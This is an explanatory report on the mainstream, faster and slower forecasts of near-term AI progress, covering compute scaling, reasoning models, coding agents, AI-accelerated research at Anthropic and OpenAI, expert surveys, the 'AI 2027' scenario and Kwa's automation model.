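# The mainstream forecast of near-term AI progress: scaling, thinking time, agents at work and self-accelerating research

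## What the forecast says and the terms it uses

The mainstream forecast of near-term AI progress is a picture of the next few years that many AI developers and forecasters share. It concerns the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude: programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can now also write software, search the web and operate other programs. The forecast makes four claims:

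- AI models become more capable when developers spend more computing power on training them.
- A trained model gives better answers when it has more time to think.
- Agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps by themselves towards a goal, will take over much of the work that people now do on computers.
- AI will speed up research on AI itself, while people go on directing that research for some years.

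Two other views share much of this picture but differ on its pace. On the faster view, AI research will become almost fully automated within about one to three years and will then accelerate sharply. On the slower view, bottlenecks, messy work and slow adoption will spread the same changes over decades.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) contains a compact version of the mainstream forecast. The company wrote that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and it expected AI to handle tasks that take days or weeks soon. It forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and, with some confidence, more significant ones from 2028. Yet it expected daily life to "still feel surprisingly constant" because people's ways of living have a lot of inertia. Even a developer can therefore forecast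 fast technical progress without forecasting equally fast social change.

### How the claims connect

The forecast begins with compute, the field's word for computing power and for the number of calculations performed. *AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a loop in which more compute makes models more capable, and the economic value expected from capable models justifies investment in more compute. Epoch argues that the most important new algorithms are general methods for putting more compute to use, but concedes that this is a key uncertainty.

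More capable models make more useful agents largely because they are more reliable. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. But it shows why a modest improvement in the model, or some extra thinking at each step, can let an agent complete much longer tasks.

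Agents that finish long tasks help make AI more capable in two ways. First, customers pay for them, and AI companies spend the revenue on more compute. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel and estimates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Second, agents write code and run experiments inside the AI companies, contributing to research that yields methods for getting more capability from the same compute. The faster view relies heavily on this second effect because research results mostly require only software changes and could take effect much sooner. Revenue growth is limited by customers' budgets, and turning revenue into compute requires building data centres.

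Some of the claims can hold without the others. For example, training gains do not depend on agents, although somebody has to keep paying for the compute. But gains from thinking time depend on training. According to Epoch, teaching models to reason at length worked only once the underlying models were large enough.

Agents could also replace a great deal of labour even if research does not accelerate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a future in which models stay at today's level but companies keep putting them to use, and a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic, which develops Claude and sells such agents, thinks a stall unlikely. Epoch notes credible arguments that ordinary tasks across the economy are easier for developers to automate than research, and that developers have more to gain from automating them, so research need not come first.

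Conversely, a laboratory could speed up its own research with agents that are good at code and experiments while most other workplaces change little. Research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Even an AI that designed its own successors would have to wait for some results. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which more intelligence cannot reveal.

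### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Its input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model a vast collection of text and it predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers track both measures on text the model has not seen, and lower is better.

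Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. A computer can check the results of many of these tasks, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to success. Models that go through enough of this training write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training compute is the total number of calculations across all these stages.

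Inference is the use of a trained model, whose parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model produces one token at a time, and each token requires computation. In practice, "thinking time" means that a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer, which uses far more inference compute than answering at once. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference at every use. Epoch expects the two totals to be comparable over a model's lifetime.

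An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The harness gives the model its goal and instructions, reads the reply, carries out any tool command in it (such as opening a file or running a program), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop runs until the agent finishes or gives up.

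Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade at the company began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

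### How researchers measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real codebase and a bug report, and its fix must pass the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable score that their results no longer show which model is better.

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which evaluators predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon can be much shorter at the higher rate. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

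The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI explains that models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150.

The ECI is more general than time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks but are easier to picture. Both measures rely on tasks with clear scoring. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tasks are tidier than real work and make AI look more capable than it is on the job.

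### Busier researchers, faster laboratories and AI that improves itself

Discussions of AI in AI research often conflate a researcher getting more done, a laboratory advancing faster, and an AI improving itself without human involvement. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it, but the idea is hard to make precise. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff put the figure at about 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and exchanging it for staff who worked four times as fast at everything from coding to meetings. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the AI was that valuable. Counts of activity are an even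 less precise measure of uplift. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Research speed-up is how many times faster AI capability advances because AI helps with the research. It is normally smaller than researcher uplift, for a reason that computer scientists call Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes

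1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Speeding up half the work tenfold gives a total gain of only about 1.8, and infinite speed on that half would do no more than double the pace. At an AI company the other half might consist of waiting for experiments on scarce chips, reviewing code and deciding what to try next.

METR found such a gap when it examined Anthropic in autumn 2026. Staff said they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of that doubling to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reported that METR gave the staff figures very little weight because they came from low-effort polls and because a gain in one person's productivity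 is not the same as a gain in the company's.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The term has a loose and a strict use, which causes much confusion. The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and in this sense it is already under way. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that AI was not there yet. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, later summarised one of the conclusions of METR's study by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

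Even if AI research no longer needed people, its speed would be uncertain. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point but doubts that this leads to runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to achieve than the last. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* treats automated research as a near-term prospect but allows that it might only speed up the familiar kind of progress.

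### From Good's argument to the laboratories' reports

The idea of machines that design better machines is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces this passage. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and machines to make all later ones. His argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people at every intellectual task, while much of the present dispute is about the period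 before that, when AI does some research tasks well and others badly.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law with model size, amount of data and training compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these inputs cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could use them to decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data.

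In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built o1 and its successors, o3 and o4-mini, on the existing model GPT-4o, and they used additional inference compute to solve hard problems. A model's capability now visibly depended on the compute used to run it as well as the compute used to train it.

Useful coding agents followed in 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview in February, when Claude was writing a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) placed the turning point in November 2025, when in his view GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became good enough to solve many harder coding problems. Use also spread outside the laboratories. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent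 activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

In 2026 the laboratories began to publish figures on how AI was changing their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* appeared on 4 June. In the first instalment of *Research acceleration*, dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also said that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

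OpenAI's second instalment came out on 18 November. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring at the company said the main ideas they named behind its two latest models all came from people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But one pretraining researcher said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had identified key insights for the newer model.

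## The mainstream view: more resources, better agents, faster research

### Extrapolating compute to 2030

*AI in 2030* makes a detailed case for the first part of the mainstream forecast. Epoch AI thinks compute drives AI progress, and that using more of it is "fundamentally what allows AI capabilities to advance". Epoch measures how fast compute has grown and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop.

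The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate it increases a thousandfold in four to five years, so Epoch expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much as the largest at the time of its study. The chips and buildings to train such a model would cost around $200 billion. AI companies' revenue had been tripling every year, and if that continued, it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify the expense. Epoch examined investment, data, chips and energy and found no single compelling reason for the growth in compute to end by 2030.

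A common objection is that better algorithms and data matter as much as compute. Epoch answers that researchers seem to need a lot of compute to develop new algorithms. Models can also now use compute to generate much of their own training data by attempting problems at length.

To get from compute to capability, Epoch extends the trends on benchmarks where scores are already rising. It observes that once models start to make real progress on a task as they grow, they tend to keep improving at it predictably. Epoch forecasts that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a description in plain language, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into formal ones, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. It regards these abilities as a minimum. It expects research done at a desk to benefit much more than research that needs experiments. Any drug approved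 by 2030, for instance, is already in development.

The method cannot predict progress on tasks where scores have not started to rise. Epoch's example was proving a substantive new theorem without help, and here the extrapolation was too cautious. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known puzzle in geometry. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the model was an ordinary language model that used no mathematical software.

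Because of the same gap, Epoch cannot use compute to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. When Epoch wrote, models still had weaknesses such as unreliable reasoning and poor use of long documents, and Epoch could not tell whether scale alone would fix them. Its argument also barely covers AI research. Epoch lists substantial automation of research among the developments that could break the trend, so the forecast's fourth claim needs separate support.

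### What the laboratories aim for and expect

That support comes mainly from the AI companies. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an AI research intern, and about a year later it declared the goal met "according to our measurements". Its definition of an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

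OpenAI intends people to supervise this system. Kahn quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the core challenge of automating AI research is keeping people involved. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns by companies will become common.

Anthropic states the mainstream forecast most fully in the middle of its three scenarios, which lies between a stall and full recursive self-improvement. In it, AI development "becomes substantially automated, but humans continue to set research directions and judge results". Efficiency gains compound, and a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes the world is probably heading into this scenario, although it also calls fully autonomous self-improvement plausible.

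Anthropic's argument depends on the view that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work. Anthropic reasons that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and that a "conservative reading" of the evidence still implies compounding acceleration.

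This last inference is weaker than the rest. Directing ten times as much work is a large gain for a researcher, but it compounds only if each new model lets the same people direct still more. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck and that its staff have many more ideas than they can pursue. Research would keep accelerating only as long as the company kept finding and removing such obstacles.

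### Which steps rest on measurement

The argument combines measured trends with extrapolations from them:

| Step | Measured | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use more compute | Training compute of leading models has grown 4–5 times a year since 2010 (Epoch AI) | Growth continues to 2030 |
| More compute makes models more capable | Loss falls as training grows, and scores on many benchmarks rise | Scores keep rising, and useful abilities rise with them |
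| Better models make agents that finish longer tasks | The 50% time horizon on software tasks has recently doubled about every four months (Anthropic) | Horizons reach weeks in 2027, and agents improve at less tidy work too |
| Agents speed up AI research | Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and carry out well-defined research tasks at OpenAI | The gains compound while people set the direction |

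If all four steps hold, by about 2030 AI will be doing much of the work people now do on computers and speeding up its own development under human direction.

Some of these extrapolations are safer than others. Growth in compute depends on money, chips and power, and outsiders can track it through companies' orders and building plans. It is much harder to tell whether skill at well-specified software tasks will carry over to jobs with vague goals and results that take months to appear. Wiblin suggests this may be the greatest remaining uncertainty about AI.

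### How far the agreement extends

People who study AI largely agree on the direction of change. The broadest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to its press release (Vietnam Investment Review, *International report maps AI safety landscape*, 2026), AI improved rapidly over the past year, especially in fields such as mathematics and coding.

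The experts were much less definite about the future. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* quotes them as saying it "is hard to predict" whether progress will remain as fast as it has been. The summary in the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* lists a slowdown or plateau before 2030 as a possibility. The report is therefore compatible with both the mainstream forecast and a much slower one.

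The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It also surveys superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. On average, the experts gave a 70% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least as great as that of electricity, and the superforecasters gave about 65%. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's importance since the previous summer.

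They forecast AGI far later than the laboratories' goals might suggest. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

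These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it does not moves the experts' midpoint to roughly the late 2050s. However, the question asks when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives. Questions about other people's judgements are easy to misread, and the institute revised its report on the panel's first survey because of an error of this kind, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

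A median of 2050 could still be consistent with the mainstream forecast, because AI could take over much digital work, and most of the labour in AI research, long before it surpassed top professionals in every occupation. The panel's shorter-term answers are a better test, and they also imply a slower pace. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Shortly before the survey closed, METR put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours less than six months later, but most of the panel evidently did not expect the trend to hold at that speed.

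Experts on the panel also differ widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even forecasters who follow AI closely have changed their minds repeatedly. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, known for forecasting very rapid progress, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026, according to FutureSearch.

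The widest gap is between people at an AI company and the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The samples, both from August 2026, included 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults. A further poll in September put the public figure at 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

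The two groups hardly differed about what AI can do now and disagreed mostly about how quickly it will improve. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group thought that existing AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But about nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each ability in the survey, between 19% and 40% of the public thought that AI would never acquire it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

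Anthropic staff's median estimate was that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of the survey. That comes close to the faster view, although people might still choose the direction in the remaining 5%.

### Jobs and growth

People who expect similar progress in AI still disagree about what it will do to the economy. In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI was unlikely to cause a jobs apocalypse and admitted he had expected more entry-level office jobs to have disappeared by then. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Both remarks appear in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

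In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's economists describe outcomes ranging from business as usual to growth faster than any in history, without committing to one. Unemployment stays within its historical range in the milder scenarios, while knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer in the extreme ones. The economist Ben Moll and a co-author doubt that growth will reach the most dramatic levels, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

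The survey answers differ just as much. When the researchers put them into Anthropic's economic model, the median answer implied US growth in 2030 of 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among staff. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

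### Forecasters with something to sell

Many of the most confident forecasts come from companies that profit if people believe them. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues that outlandish predictions have fuelled a frenzy of investment and are now needed to sustain it. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that its models would soon match or exceed top human experts in most professional fields. It also implied that its potential market was worth $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on the pay of the world's knowledge workers.

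Self-interest does not fully explain what Anthropic's staff believe. If they were only promoting the product, they would probably rate today's models more highly than the public does. Familiarity with AI explains some of the gap between their forecasts and the public's. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, twice the share among people who had never used it. The figure for Anthropic's staff was 96%, and we cannot judge from their familiarity or self-interest whether they are right.

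Organisations outside the AI companies find similar trends. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since September 2024 has been two to three times as fast as between 2022 and 2024, although Wiblin cautions that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. These evaluators also don't simply repeat the companies' enthusiasm. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and forecast that it would multiply that value by 2.5 a year later, but METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

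The evaluators are not wholly separate from the industry. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, for example, although Epoch states that the conclusions are its own. More importantly, their measurements confirm that progress has been fast but do not confirm companies' predicted dates for future advances. The expert panel could see the same published trends, and Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell "far short" of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

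## The faster view: AI research automates itself within a few years

People who hold the faster view expect AI to be able to do nearly all AI research sometime between 2027 and 2029. They expect progress to accelerate sharply afterwards because a company with one automated researcher can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. In a 2026 paper, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), although the researchers consider this outcome uncertain.

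### The "AI 2027" scenario

The best-known version of the faster view is "AI 2027", a detailed story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released it in April 2025. The story's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously written a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". His co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader could mistake that forecast for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. OpenAI later hired Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

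In the story, OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The authors express the effect as a speed multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes account of the time that experiments need, so it measures research speed-up rather than researcher uplift. It leaves out growth in compute. It stands at 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 with the next generation of models, by which time OpenBrain's researchers have become managers of AI teams. The company then passes three milestones:

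| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, better than the best human researchers | Late summer 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligence | Virtually every intellectual task, much better than the best humans | Around the end of 2027 | 2,000 |

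When the superhuman coder arrives, people still have better research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Cheap, fast coding helps OpenBrain train models with better taste, which take over the rest of the work. AI 2027 does not predict that a high multiplier will last. At a multiplier of 100, a company would get through years of research in weeks and soon reach the diminishing returns that human researchers would have reached much later.

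AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that AI 2027 forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons. The forecast also used a more detailed model of the gaps between benchmark tasks and real engineering. For the later milestones, it estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and divided by the multiplier. At a multiplier of 25, a step that would take people ten years would take less than five months. The later dates therefore depend heavily on multipliers that nobody has yet observed.

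*AI 2027* describes faster progress than some of its authors expected. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030. By the time they released it, even Kokotajlo expected things to take longer, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

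### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous forecast, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. The headline dates were May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence, as the Japanese editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder.

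The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These forecasts were very uncertain. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

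By August the group's preferred method was to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19:

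5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. However, the evidence on present uplift was poor. Kokotajlo considered figures from 1.04 (a METR study that METR believed was biased downwards) to 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff). With the same doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and one of 4 would move it to September 2027.

One of the group's two other methods extrapolated time horizons, and the other extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose those inputs. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have favoured their existing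 views without realising it.

The dates moved again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

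Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. They calculated that AI's contribution to the doubling was a 1.7-fold research speed-up. Todd had estimated in the spring that a researcher uplift of 1.6 would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

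The authors then tried several ways of forecasting when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations of research taste, uplift and automation gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later.

Most of these calculations use data from Anthropic alone, and METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Filtering is also a problem when the model gave the observed result such a low probability, because if the model's structure is wrong, the few simulations that match may still give bad predictions. The authors looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

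Others who take the faster view seriously are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, though, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their minds because of METR should have listened to the companies months earlier. Todd once expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if trends merely continued. He later calculated from Anthropic's internal figures, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

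In May, before METR's investigation, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 30% chance by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that AI could train a more powerful successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Alexander was more cautious in June, although he had helped write "AI 2027". In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2034, that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

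### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see what drives its results. Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight. His median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

The model has two equations. One gives the rate at which software efficiency, *S*, improves:

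d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is human research labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster. In the other equation, *f* follows an S-shaped curve as *C* × *S* grows, so better software and more compute lead to more automation, which speeds up software improvement.

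People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI has automated 99% of tasks, they can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining one. But research also needs compute, so Kwa's model raises that 100 to a power, α, of between about 0.1 and 0.35. This means that 99% automation makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast with the same staff and compute. "AI 2027" has a multiplier of 25 at a similar stage.

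Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay automation or limit its effects. The first is that AI never automates every task, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually automates all coding. The second is that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another, whereas the AI Futures Model allows this to a small extent. The third is that time horizons grow no faster than exponentially. Kwa also leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the second phase of acceleration in the AI Futures Model. One difference works in the other direction, because Kwa lets extra compute make up for scarce labour slightly more easily.

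The forecast is most sensitive to β and to how much better AI must become to automate more of the work. Kwa assumes that *C* × *S* must grow by a factor of between about 4 and 67 for automation to rise from 50% to 73%. He spent about 15 hours on the project and calls his inputs educated guesses. He could not test the forecast against past data because AI did little research before 2025. Still, he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

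The gap between 2032 and the November forecasts of 2027 also reflects different starting points. Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25–50% of tasks in January 2026. In Kwa's equation, a research speed-up of 1.7 would require at least 78% automation, even with the highest value of α. But according to InfoCom, Anthropic reported that in August AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. The 78% and 26% figures measure different things, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead. Still, they are far enough apart to suggest that METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high or that Kwa's model understates the value of partial automation.

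### What the early dates require

AI research will become almost fully automated by 2027–2029 only if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at least as fast as it has been, coding skill carries over to the rest of research, and no input becomes a hard limit.

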